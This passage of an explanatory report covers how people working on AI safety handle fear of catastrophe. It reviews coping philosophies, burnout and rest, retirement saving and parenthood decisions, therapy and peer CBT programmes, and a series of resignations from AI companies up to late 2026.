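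Valentine returned to the subject in mid-2025 with *Consider chilling out in 2028*, this time presenting the theory as a possibility. He suggested that some people might carry pain from before they could speak, like an infant whom nobody picks up, and might describe the world as horrifying because they have no other way to cry. When others agree that it is horrifying, these people feel heard but not comforted, so they cry louder. He remembered explaining humanity's neglected problems to a man at a retreat in about 2015. The man didn't follow it all, but he noticed that Valentine was upset and offered a hug, and Valentine burst into tears.

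He also doubted that frightening people into action helps. When a danger unfolds over decades, he argued, fear exhausts people without helping them escape it. He wanted the community to describe a future it hoped for, and compared this to offering a toddler another toy when taking away a marker pen.

Valentine proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt basically as it had in mid-2025, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The first commenter objected that most people with fairly short timelines expected the critical period around 2032 to 2037, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. Some invented numbers illustrate the objection. If a calm 2028 has a 95% chance on Valentine's theory and an 80% chance on the theory that the danger is real, it should move someone from even odds to only 54% in favour of Valentine. A calm 2028 would be stronger evidence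 against forecasters who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they give it a 40% chance, it should move the same person from even odds to 70%. Even then, it would mainly show that the forecasts were too early, and people can be wrong about dates for reasons unrelated to childhood.

### Doing one's best

In *A Way To Be Okay* (2023), Duncan Sabien looks for something that a catastrophe couldn't take away. He begins with a rule he gives middle-school pupils, not to put their "victory conditions" in someone else's head. A child who can feel settled only after a parent admits to having been unfair lets the parent decide whether that ever happens. Sabien thinks people who can feel all right only if humanity survives have made the same mistake on a larger scale.

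Sabien combines this with a theory that people feel all right when they have a plan and expect it to succeed. If the plan requires another 30 years of life, bad news about AI wrecks it, and they become depressed, search frantically for a new plan, or deceive themselves. His solution is a plan whose success depends only on the person, which is to do the best one can with what one has and judge oneself by that alone. He thought it frighteningly likely that he would die before his child's twelfth birthday. He was grieving but didn't feel broken, because he trusted himself to do what he could.

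Sabien's standard goes further than Yudkowsky's proposal. By Yudkowsky's measure, a researcher who spends five years on a method that turns out to be useless may have added no bits, and so earned no dignity. Sabien would count the same researcher as having succeeded if they made a reasonable attempt.

People who feel guilty whenever they rest could turn the standard against themselves, since they never believe they have done their best. Sabien tries to prevent this with the idea of a "fabricated option", something that seems possible but never was. Someone who regrets not working last Sunday may be comparing the real Sunday with one on which they weren't exhausted. But it is often hard to know where one's limit was, and people who tend to blame themselves will usually conclude that they could have done more.

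Sabien also argues that good times count even if they don't last. Whatever one thinks of the American occupation of Afghanistan, girls there went to school for nearly twenty years, and the Taliban's return didn't undo those years. In the same way, a day lived well isn't wasted if everybody dies tomorrow. He wrote the essay alongside Gretta Duleba, whose *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023) is for people "pretty freaked out" about any large threat, including climate change and pandemics. Duleba puts more weight on staying in the present and accepting what one feels.

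C. S. Lewis had made a related argument about nuclear weapons, which Clara Collier read aloud at a gathering of the Bay Area community in December 2022. Lewis wrote that everyone was already sentenced to death before the atomic bomb, and that if the bomb came, it should find people working, reading and bathing their children. The comparison comforts some people, but most people who know they will die can still expect their children and the things they care about to carry on, and extinction would take that away.

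### Looking at the danger, and deciding to stay sane

That loss is central to *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, which the LessWrong user Ruby published in April 2025. Ruby compares the feeling to loving someone who has a terminal illness and a few years left, except that everyone has the illness. Three years earlier, Ruby had advised people to be gentle with themselves and not to act rashly, but later came to think this advice was incomplete.

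The new answer is to accept the feeling without accepting the situation. Ruby thinks that people can tolerate almost any emotion and that fighting an emotion makes it worse. People can be afraid and still have a good meal or an afternoon with their child, and the fear often fades into the background when they don't fight it. Ruby accepts getting rid of the fear by changing the world or correcting a false belief, but not by taking comfort in a falsehood or avoiding the subject so thoroughly that one might as well not believe in the danger.

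Ruby has chosen to be a "Looker", someone who keeps looking at the danger. Since most people look far too little, Ruby would rather err by looking too much and accepts that this will hurt. The choice may suit people who tend to avoid bad news, but someone who already checks AI news every hour could take "don't look away" as permission to continue. Ruby does say that people shouldn't look all the time, and advises those who can't think about anything else to get treatment for the anxiety itself.

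The guide also warns that certainty of doom can be tempting, because a person who gives humanity no chance can't be disappointed by more bad news. Ruby feels this temptation but resists it, allowing perhaps a 3% or 5% chance that things go well. Yudkowsky describes self-deception as a way to feel more hopeful, but Ruby shows that people who find hope painful can also deceive themselves to feel less hopeful.

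In December 2025, Yudkowsky published *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, an account of how he copes, because Raymond Arnold, a fellow LessWrong member, had asked him to. He wrote that he didn't expect it to help more than a few people. He considers going mad at the end of the world a cliché, and as an author he refuses to write himself that way. He also reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him, and he has no patience with people who turn a danger to everyone into a story about their own guilt.

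His last method is simply to decide to stay sane. He explains it by describing how he sometimes gets out of bed. He finds his mental image of what he is about to do, changes it from lying there to getting up, and lets his body follow. The image feels like a prediction but works as a plan. Similarly, he doesn't tell himself that he will do something stupid or dramatic when the news gets worse. He thinks people who keep saying it would be natural to fall apart may be instructing themselves to do so.

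Arnold found this helpful. He had noticed that he tended towards melodrama and could sometimes just drop it. Others said it missed their problem. One commenter had no plans to go insane but was "certainly pretty anxious about everyone dying". For people who already have anxiety, a way to avoid dramatic behaviour does little about the dread, the bad sleep or the tight chest. Another commenter had once asked a friend with an eating disorder whether she had considered not having it, and two weeks later the friend thanked them for helping to cure her. The commenter still expected such advice to be "profoundly unhelpful" to more than 95% of people in the friend's position.

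Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. He called doing crazy things because the world is ending a "skill issue", but said that medication might be easier and more effective for people who do them because of a problem with brain chemistry. He also said that his method doesn't remove suffering, just as a decision doesn't stop a hot stove from hurting. He and the anxious commenter may not disagree about much, because he was explaining how to behave while afraid and the commenter wanted to be less afraid.

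Another objection was that people may not know what sane behaviour would be. For example, someone who finds meaning in leaving a mark on the world has to find it elsewhere if the world won't survive. Yudkowsky replied that staying still and dying quietly was a better plan than going crazy, and that people could replace it whenever they thought of something better. This sets a minimum, but people who can't see the point of their work need more than that.

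### What each position does with fear

The positions differ most in how they tell a frightened person to treat the fear.

| Position | What to do with fear | Whom it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Death with dignity | Keep it from distorting your judgement, and take pride in each gain in the odds | People who hear it as giving up |
| Ladish | Answer it with hope, and look for ways to win | People who become attached to a bad plan |
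| Turner | Let go of it if you can, since no forecast requires it | People who can't let go of it |
| Valentine | Calm the body and look for older pain before trusting your thoughts | People whose fear really is about AI |
| Sabien | Grieve, but don't judge yourself by the outcome | People who never think they have done enough |
| Ruby | Make room for it, and keep looking at the danger | People who already can't look away |
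| Yudkowsky in 2025 | Don't let it decide how you behave | People who need the fear itself to ease |

Some of this advice conflicts. Ruby advises frightened people to keep looking at the danger, while Valentine advises them to turn away from it for a while. Both could be right about different people, which is why so many of these writers tell readers to find what works for them. But fear makes it hard to choose well. Someone who checks the news compulsively will probably prefer Ruby's advice, and someone who avoids the subject will probably prefer Valentine's.

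Nobody seems to have tested any of these positions. The evidence for each is that it helped the writer and some commenters, and readers it didn't help may have stopped reading. At least two of the positions wouldn't be hard to test, because Yudkowsky and Ladish disagree about something measurable. An AI safety course could assign students by lottery to a session on dignity or a session on outs. A month later, each student would propose plans for reducing the risk and estimate how likely each plan was to work. Experienced researchers would then judge the plans without knowing who had attended which session. If Ladish is right, the students who learned about dignity should propose fewer plans and feel worse. If Yudkowsky is right, the students who learned about outs should be more overconfident about their plans.

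## Working habits, life plans and professional help

Someone who expects an AI catastrophe still has to decide whether to work on Sunday, how much to pay into a pension and whether to have a child. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez said that such decisions all raise the question of how much of your life you may keep for yourself. People in AI safety give each other conflicting answers.

### Rest and sacrifice

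Greenberg argues for rest mainly because it helps people get more done. Olympic athletes who care only about winning still take days off and vary their training, because training at full intensity every day would injure them. He thinks people working on extinction risk should rest for the same reason, even if they give no weight to their own happiness.

Greenberg also treats a person's output as the product of three factors: hours worked, work done per hour, and the importance of the work. Going from 50 to 60 hours a week adds nothing if the work done per hour falls by a sixth, while moving to a project that matters twice as much doubles the output with no extra hours. He says adding hours is often the worst way for productive people to get more done, though he is prone to it himself.

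Some people in the field distrust this kind of argument. Rodriguez said they suspect that "sustainability" is an excuse for self-indulgence. She replied that a holiday can be both pleasant and useful. Greenberg thinks that too much strictness can itself cause self-deception, because people who must justify everything by its effect on the world will claim that they see friends to be more effective, when they just like their friends.

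A better argument for sacrifice is that there may be little time left. Suppose a researcher does 30% more work than usual for eight months, then burns out and does only 20% of the usual amount. The researcher does 10.4 months' worth of work in the first eight months, but a colleague working at a normal pace catches up at the end of month 11 and then pulls ahead for as long as the burnout lasts. Overworking helps only if the most important work has to happen within those 11 months.

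These numbers are invented, but any sprint that ends in a long burnout has a similar break-even point, and forecasts are too vague for someone to know which side of it they are on. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, which could have meant two months away or thirteen. Someone who sprints too early may also be exhausted when the work matters most.

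Greenberg asked survey respondents what advice they would give someone like them entering their field. Many recommended working at a sustainable pace and having friends outside the community. They also advised acting on early signs of burnout, such as poor sleep or waking up stressed. Because respondents were self-selected, the survey may have missed people who worked very hard and were glad they did.

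### News, fear and guilt

Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. Many people in AI safety need more than that, so he suggests that they choose a few trusted sources and ignore everything else. As with a reliable to-do list, people who trust their sources can stop worrying about what they have missed.

Many people scroll through social media because they need a rest, but scrolling doesn't give them one. Greenberg advises them to choose another restful activity that they will be glad to have done, such as walking the dog or calling a friend. Replacing the scrolling with work usually fails because they still need to rest.

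For people who think their fear is justified, he borrows a question from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise CBT. If you had a dial that controlled your fear, where would you set it? Patients sometimes resist therapy because they think the therapist wants to turn their fear down to zero. Rodriguez said she would turn hers down a long way but not to zero. The question lets someone seek relief without first deciding that the danger is small.

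Greenberg calls guilt and harsh self-criticism "dirty fuel", a phrase from his podcast guest Stephen Zerfas, and contrasts them with motives such as curiosity and working with others. He recommends trying these other motives on small tasks before relying on them for anything important.

He also suggests that people who feel isolated should talk about how their work affects them instead of arguing about whether AI is dangerous. A relative who thinks extinction is science fiction may still sympathise with someone who finds their job disturbing. Rodriguez doubted that all of her friends and family would be able to sympathise in this way.

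These suggestions draw on more than 100 self-help books and more than 20 therapies that Greenberg and the clinical psychologist Jeremy Stevenson reviewed for a book. Good evidence supports some of the methods in other settings, but nobody seems to have tested them on people in AI safety.

### Walking away from the front lines

One EA Forum post gives more drastic advice to people who are frantically reading about alignment because they feel stressed. It urges them to stop and leave the front lines, where responsibility is most direct. Each extra hour of study teaches a newcomer less than the one before, so someone who won't solve alignment single-handedly may help more by doing something else, such as relieving researchers of chores and distractions. Panic also makes people bad at research. The author accepts that full-time research could still be the best choice for some readers.

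According to the post, people are responsible for results, not effort. That view could relieve the guilt of people who achieve something without suffering for it. Duncan Sabien's standard of doing one's best is almost the reverse, but it could also relieve guilt, in people whose honest attempts fail.

A commenter replied that alignment research might no longer be the most important work, because there may not be enough time to solve the problem. Persuading AI companies to stop or governments to agree to a moratorium could matter more. If so, a stressed researcher who switches to campaigning could end up under even more pressure.

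Some respondents to Greenberg's survey became less anxious once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health. This is compatible with the post, because someone could give up reading forecasts all night and take on a defined task instead.

Leaving a stressful position can help even when a person's beliefs stay the same. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes (2024) remembers meeting a machine learning PhD student in spring 2021 who felt lonely and a bit crazy because nobody in the lab took AI risk seriously. A year later the student had quit and felt much better, but still thought AI would probably kill him. Quitting may not have been the only reason he felt better, because Tobes had suspected that loneliness during lockdown was part of the problem.

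### Saving for retirement

The title of that post comes from a conversation at a London party in summer 2022. An alignment researcher cheerfully told Tobes that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to pay in less too.

*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, now MIRI's president, still has the retirement account he opened at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity doesn't have another decade, though he doesn't think catastrophe is inevitable.

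Some nuclear strategists also doubted that they would live to retire. Nielsen (2026), in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*, quotes Daniel Ellsberg's memoir of working at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. Ellsberg and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, turned down its very generous retirement plan in their late twenties because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Ellsberg lived to 92, which shows how long a person may have to live with such a decision, though it doesn't prove that the risk was small.

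The best-known case for saving is Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), which argues that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even for people with a high p(doom). A normal future could still happen, and people who aren't prepared for it will worry about it and find it harder to admit they were wrong. Mowshowitz recommends saving most of what one otherwise would and avoiding large debts other than a mortgage, because someone who borrows until 2033 expecting the world to end first will need the money if it doesn't.

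Annapurna (2026) asked on LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* A reply posted that November argued that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them.

That is true, but it doesn't show how much to save. Take a 30-year-old American woman who earns $80,000 and would normally save $8,000 a year until she is 67. She is thinking of stopping for ten years and starting again at 40 if life is still normal. Assume her investments grow 4% a year after inflation.

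Ten years of saving would give her about $96,000 at 40, which would grow to $277,000 by the time she was 67. If she stops, she can spend an extra $80,000 in her thirties. Saving is the better choice on average if the chance of living normally to retirement, *p*, satisfies

*p* × $277,000 > $80,000,

which means *p* has to be above 29%. If her employer adds 50 cents to every dollar she saves, the break-even point falls to 19%.

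| | 75% chance of living normally to retirement | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of saving $80,000, without an employer contribution | $208,000 | $28,000 |
| Average value with 50 cents added per dollar | $312,000 | $42,000 |
| Is it reasonable to stop? | No | Yes |

If she stops saving and then lives normally, she will have about $920 a month less in retirement, assuming she withdraws 4% of her savings a year. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, gives the average US state pension as $2,095 a month. Including that pension, her monthly income would be about $3,350 instead of $4,270, a drop of 22%. She could avoid the loss by saving $5,900 more each year from age 40. If she never starts saving again, she will lose about half her retirement income.

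If she saves and then dies in a catastrophe at 40, she will have gone without a tenth of her salary for ten years. She may lose less, because she can withdraw the money early. Mowshowitz points out that Americans can usually empty a retirement account within about a week if they pay the tax and a 10% penalty. On $96,000, the penalty would be $9,600. Saving is therefore much easier to undo than not saving, unless the catastrophe comes without warning.

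The example gives different answers when applied to people's actual forecasts. In June 2023, Tobes asked guests at an AI governance event in London to put their forecasts on a wall. The largest group gave a 25% chance of catastrophe and expected very capable AI in about 20 years. The second largest gave about 75% and seven years. Assuming that life continues normally if there is no catastrophe, people in the largest group should keep saving. Those in the second group have a 25% chance of a normal retirement, so they could reasonably stop saving if their employer adds nothing, but not if it adds 50 cents for each dollar they save.

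The calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable at 35 and at 70, but the first few dollars matter most to a pensioner with almost nothing. This is a reason to save less rather than stop saving. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, Denkenberger (2025) suggests multiplying one's normal savings by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. The woman in the example would save $6,000 a year if she put that chance at 75%, and $800 if she put it at 10%.

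A standard economic model gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, that she has no other retirement income, and that *b* is the weight she gives to retirement. The best share of income to save is then

*pb* ÷ (1 + *pb*).

If someone should save 10% of their income when a normal retirement is certain, they should save 7.7% if the chance of one is 75%, and 1.1% if it is 10%. A state pension would make it easier to defend stopping saving altogether.

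Denkenberger thinks people should save more than the rule says if their employers contribute generously or if they expect AI to take their jobs soon. Some people would save even more, because savings could matter a great deal in a future that is neither catastrophic nor normal. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* would rather save $1,000 today if AI could turn it into $1 million by 2040, though it isn't clear that money will still be worth anything. Stopping saving therefore makes sense only if there is a high chance that savings will be useless because everyone is either dead or rich.

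Many people compromise. A commenter in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* still saves for retirement but spends more freely and throws more parties. Jeff Kaufman, in *Personal AI Planning*, thinks serious changes could come within two to five years, and he takes this seriously in his work on detecting pathogens. In his personal life he mostly ignores it, saving for retirement and booking dance gigs a year or more ahead.

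### Study and children

A long degree is harder to undo than a pension, because students can't get back the years they spend on it. Someone who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 will finish in 2032. Leading figures in the field estimated when there would be an even chance of AI that could automate most jobs, and their median date was 2033. The degree may still make sense if the research is useful along the way, but less so if the student mainly wants the qualification. Mowshowitz recommends staying flexible and learning skills that would be useful in any case.

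Parents face a similar problem with their children's schooling. Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, thinks the usual path from school to a good college and a career will probably change a lot in her children's lifetimes. But it would have been premature to stop teaching children blacksmithing in 1750, because factories took a long time to replace it. She doesn't want a mistake about AI or its timing to leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal future.

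People disagree more strongly about whether to have children. Mowshowitz says yes, because children make the world better even if it then ends, and because he would rather exist briefly than never. He also doubts that childless people get much more done, since anyone can do only so much creative work in a day. He would consider different advice for only a few people in unusually important positions. He wouldn't hide the risk from his own children, but he sees no use in telling them that they may not grow up.

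One LessWrong reader has decided against having children, purely because they might die young. A commenter on *Mourning a life without AI* disputed a common defence of parenthood, that people have always had children in dangerous times. The commenter argued that parents in the past knew a child might die but still expected their children to grow up and have families. Someone with a 75% p(doom) and seven-year timelines expects that their children probably won't live long enough to do so.

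Rodriguez wanted to be a mother but felt she ought to work 80 hours a week. She used Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which people treat conflicting wishes as separate parts of themselves and listen to each one. She acknowledged the part of her that wanted to work more, grieved for what that part would lose, and chose to have a child. Greenberg thinks that ignoring an important value makes people feel it more strongly and can lead to burnout. If so, someone who gives up parenthood for work may lose some of the output they hoped to gain, depending on how much they had wanted a child.

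### Therapists and directories

In Greenberg's survey, therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family stood out as the most helpful of the things respondents had tried. This is only weak evidence that they work, because people often seek help when they feel worst and might have improved anyway.

A therapist who knows AI safety may understand clients faster, and can save them from spending a session explaining alignment. A specialist may also share a client's beliefs too readily to notice when fear has distorted them. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* is by a psychotherapist who works with people in the field, but no study seems to have compared specialists like this with ordinary therapists.

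The EA Mental Health Navigator lists about 80 providers, and readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have their own list of recommended clinicians. The community member who wrote about Greenberg's results hadn't found these lists very helpful and wanted a vetted, regularly updated network of clinicians with AI safety clients. Someone who works in mental health replied that staff shortages and burnout among clinicians made this nearly impossible for now, and recommended training lay people to help.

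### Peer CBT groups

Rethink Wellbeing already trains lay volunteers for its CBT Lab. *12 weeks to feel better and do more good* describes the programme, which places six to eight participants in an online group with a trained volunteer. Participants spend four to six hours a week on exercises and meetings for eight weeks, then meet again in week 12. CBT can be unhelpful when it asks people to reassess the evidence for extinction, but the programme also covers perfectionism and disillusionment.

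In 2026 Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead wrote that, judging by past groups, participants might gain four to eight productive hours a week. Inga, who also writes for the organisation, gave a figure of about six hours in the title of a post. The figures come from comparing participants' answers before and after the programme.

An early study covered 42 people in seven groups. On average they reported working 23 hours a week beforehand and 28 afterwards. They also said that mental health problems impaired their work less, which Rethink Wellbeing counted as another 3.6 hours. That makes 8.6 hours in total, or 37% of the original 23. In a later evaluation, *How the CBT Lab Amplifies Effective Altruists’ Impact*, 48 people reported a gain of eight hours, but the headline results covered only those who completed the programme.

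Several things could inflate these gains. People tend to join such a programme when they are struggling, and many would have felt better 12 weeks later without it. Those it didn't help may have dropped out, and those who stayed estimated their own productivity. The average of 23 hours at the start also suggests that many participants were students, part-time workers or people with reduced hours, so the result may not apply to a researcher who already works 60, for whom five extra hours could even be a bad sign.

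Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges much of this. *Can Rethink Wellbeing rival GiveWell's Top Charities?* warns that the results might not be causal and calls for a randomised trial. The organisation has since completed a preregistered trial, but participants chose which version of the programme to join and there was no untreated group, so the trial still can't show how much of the improvement the programme caused. For comparison, a before-and-after study of mental health patients that used the same productivity questionnaire and Irish salary data found improvements of only 6–9%.

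Even a small real effect could make the programme worthwhile. It takes 32 to 48 hours over eight weeks, so a lasting gain of one hour a week would make up for that time within a year. Rethink Wellbeing could measure the true effect by admitting half its applicants immediately and the other half three months later. If both groups improved equally during those three months, the programme would not be the cause.

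### Employers and support circles

Employers can pay for therapy or train managers to notice when staff are struggling. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* proposes offering structured therapy before people get into difficulty, and estimates that about $300,000 would fund this and its other suggestions. Rethink Wellbeing has considered offering its groups through employers. There seem to be no published results from AI safety organisations for either approach. Any such scheme would have to keep participation confidential.

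In support circles, people meet regularly to talk about how they are coping, usually with a light-touch facilitator. At least one member of the EA community has tried them, but the evidence for them is anecdotal. Someone from another safety-critical industry recalled that working groups set up to solve technical problems across companies also helped them stop feeling alone with a difficult problem. Such working groups might attract people who would never join a support group.

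### Spare capacity

In 2026 a coach wrote that providers in the EA community had plenty of room for new clients. The coach counted 122 members in an online channel for coaches and therapists. Outside conferences, the coach had received about a dozen enquiries from the community in nearly five years and had formally coached fewer than half of those people. The coach could not explain why people who needed help weren't contacting providers.

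Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead thinks many people don't hear about the help available. The organisation offers its programme free to participants but advertises it mainly on the forums, in Slack groups and through organisations where it has contacts, so people outside those networks may never see it. The community member's trouble with directories suggests that even someone who finds 80 names may not know whom to trust.

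The coach's experience may also reflect demand for coaching more than demand for help in general. The coach admits doing little to attract clients, and someone with depression may want a therapist instead. When Rethink Wellbeing offered its group programme in 2023, more than 350 effective altruists applied despite little advertising, so demand for a structured programme can be high even when individual coaches get few enquiries.

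The providers may not have much spare capacity either. If a third of the 1,100 people who work full time at AI safety organisations are burnt out, there would be between four and five of them for each of the 80 listed providers, who also see clients from the rest of the EA community. A directory of providers with openings, and a survey of whether distressed people had looked for help and what had stopped them, would show whether the field needs more providers or better ways to find them.

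## Why people leave, and what they say about it

Some people leave AI safety jobs because rest and therapy haven't helped, but others leave without ever having been distressed. Suppose four people resign from the same AI company on the same day. An engineer thinks the company is rushing towards disaster and no longer wants to help. A theorist likes the company but no longer believes anyone's research will change the outcome. A manager has slept badly for a year and can't face another product launch. An evaluator has accepted a better job near her parents.

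People leave for four main reasons: fear of the technology or protest at an employer, loss of hope that the work helps, exhaustion or ill health, and ordinary career reasons. Each calls for a different response. A slower release schedule might keep an engineer who would otherwise resign in protest, and six months' leave might keep an exhausted manager, but neither would do much for a theorist who has lost hope that the work helps. The engineer may be frightened of AI and still sleep well, so a resignation in protest isn't necessarily a sign of burnout.

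Outsiders mostly have to rely on what people say about why they left, and those statements can leave things out. A burnt-out manager who is looking for work has a reason to write about "new challenges", and an angry engineer may stay silent to avoid losing friends at the company.

### Departures before September 2026

OpenAI lost several prominent safety staff in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team that worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, left in May. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI and that he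 was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for very advanced AI, left that October. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, which are career reasons, but he also thought no company was ready for such AI.

Until May 2024, staff leaving OpenAI had a financial reason to keep quiet. The company asked them to sign agreements not to criticise it, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel the shares of people who refused. Kokotajlo refused anyway, and OpenAI dropped the policy after Vox reported on it. So if someone left before then without explaining why, their silence doesn't show that they were content.

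Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI two months earlier. He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, and he wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family or need his retirement savings. He also said he was enjoying a break. His statement describes more personal distress than most, but he attributed it to the technology and didn't say he had burnt out.

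Some people moved in the opposite direction. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, Joe Carlsmith left in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He showed his farewell post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was in peril from a whole set of connected crises, not just AI. Gizmodo traced one of his footnotes to a book about "CosmoErotic Humanism", a philosophy that blames such crises on a collapse of shared values. In mild protest, Sharma also wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He said he hoped to study poetry.

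### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought staff at OpenAI, his previous employer, hadn't grasped what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

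Coxon's complaint was narrower than some retellings suggest. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such powerful AI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call the work fake. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it would have to cut corners later. He quit because models were becoming harder to monitor just as the pressure to win was growing.

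He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He gave up money to speak, so he probably believed what he said. That makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company, as some people suspected, though it doesn't make his forecast any more accurate. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which he was criticising just as harshly.

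By his own account, Coxon left out of fear of the technology and in protest at both employers. He didn't say he was exhausted, and he wasn't a safety researcher. He worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. His exit is therefore weak evidence about burnout in the AI safety community.

He did describe other people's fear. In the posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) recounts the BBC interview he gave a few days later. He said that staff at the companies were frightened, and described colleagues who were quietly making backup plans. Some were thinking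 of buying rural property in case society became unstable. He also said that most researchers still hoped AI would help to cure diseases.

Coxon couldn't say how many colleagues felt this way, and people who shared his fears were probably the most likely to confide in him. But others who knew the companies supported his general account. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the extinction risk while publicly agreeing with Coxon. A few hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he wondered "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

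Hubinger and Marks seem to share most of Coxon's beliefs about the danger, but they stayed. They differed from him on whether a worried person does more good inside the company. Fear of AI is therefore a poor predictor of whether someone will resign.

### The exits around it

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI smarter than any person, and that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. His departure was both a protest and an ordinary change of job, since he was moving to METR, an independent evaluator, where he would continue to work on safety.

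Benton had planned to explain the move eventually, and Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. One famous exit can encourage others to explain theirs, so public statements can cluster even if people aren't leaving any faster.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson seems to have been protesting against the company. "Broken" could also describe a workplace that wears people out, but it doesn't show that he was worn out.

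The table below sorts these cases by what each person said.

| Person | Employer and date of leaving | Stated reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Protest | AI forecasting |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Protest | Safety research at Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Career | Founded a company to build safe superintelligence |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Career | Independent AI policy work |
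| Steven Adler | OpenAI, November 2024 | Fear of the technology | A break, then writing on AI safety |
| Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, late 2025 | Career | Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Mild protest and a different life | Hoped to study poetry |
| Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Protest and career | METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Fear and protest | Left the industry |
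| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | Protest | Unknown |

None of the ten seems to have named exhaustion or loss of hope as the main reason for leaving. Yet even after a generous correction for self-selection, Greenberg's survey suggests that about a third of people in this kind of work have burned out. So most people who burn out must stay, leave without a public statement, or give another reason.

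### Bengio's call, and the case for staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to quit the leading companies. He addressed it to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would prevent it in time, but he could no longer believe this after ChatGPT appeared.

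His confession is also a warning to people who stay. Someone with a fascinating job, a high salary and close friends at work will find it easy to believe that the job makes the world safer. People can also deceive themselves about leaving. An exhausted researcher may find it easier to resign on principle than to admit they need a rest, and may then be surprised to feel better while still believing that AI will probably kill everyone.

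The usual argument for staying is that someone else would do the job, probably with less concern for safety. The strength of this argument depends on the job. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost someone who made its models more capable, which a person who wants AI to slow down would welcome. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of its ability to notice danger, though the researcher may be able to do similar work elsewhere, as Benton intended to.

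Departures also change a team's average opinion. Ten people might put the chance of catastrophe at 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, an average of 25%. If the three most worried people resign, the average falls to about 14%, though nobody has changed their mind. The next time the team debates whether to delay a model, fewer people will argue for a delay.

Bengio's proposal would avoid this problem only if enough people left together to make the companies change course. A company can replace one safety researcher within months, especially with thousands of fellowship graduates looking for work, but it would struggle to replace forty at once. So each person's decision depends on what they expect their colleagues to do, and the first to leave lose their income and influence without knowing whether anyone will follow.

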